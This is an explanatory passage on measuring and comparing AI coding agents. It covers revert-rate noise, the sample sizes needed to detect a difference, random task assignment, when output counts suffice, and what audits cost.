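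Noise is harder to deal with. In the example, developers reverted 10% of Agent A's merged changes and 25% of Agent B's, but with so few changes the true gap could be from about 3 to 27 points. Detecting a gap that large takes about 100 merged changes per agent, if the company wants an 80% chance of noticing it and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Distinguishing a 10% revert rate from a 15% one takes nearly 700. Many teams don't have that many tasks. They can compare the agents on cost and on a small audit, and accept that two similar agents may be impossible to rank. They could count tool calls precisely instead, but that wouldn't help them tell which agent does good work.

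Randomly assigning tasks to two agents solves much of the attribution problem. If the agents get similar tasks and the same reviewers, a difference in results too large for chance probably comes from the agents, so nobody has to work out how much of a successful fix came from the agent, the reviewer or the person who described the bug. This doesn't help with distant results such as the company's annual profit, which one agent's bug fixes will hardly affect.

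Sometimes an output count is the best measure available. Suppose an agent has to convert 3,000 product records to a new format, and a separate program can check every field of each record. The records are all about the same size, the agent can't create extra ones, and correct records are what the company wants. Correct records per dollar is a better measure here than a survey or results collected a month later. But success on such work is weak evidence of how the agent would do on work that is less clearly defined and harder to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this point about research agents, whose progress on easily verified tasks had prompted speculation that they could soon automate AI research.

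An output count is also good enough when little depends on the decision. Auditing 50 cases at half an hour each costs $2,500 at $100 an hour. A team choosing between two agents that each cost $200 a month, for work that is easy to undo, should count accepted changes of similar size, look closely at five or ten of them and pick an agent.
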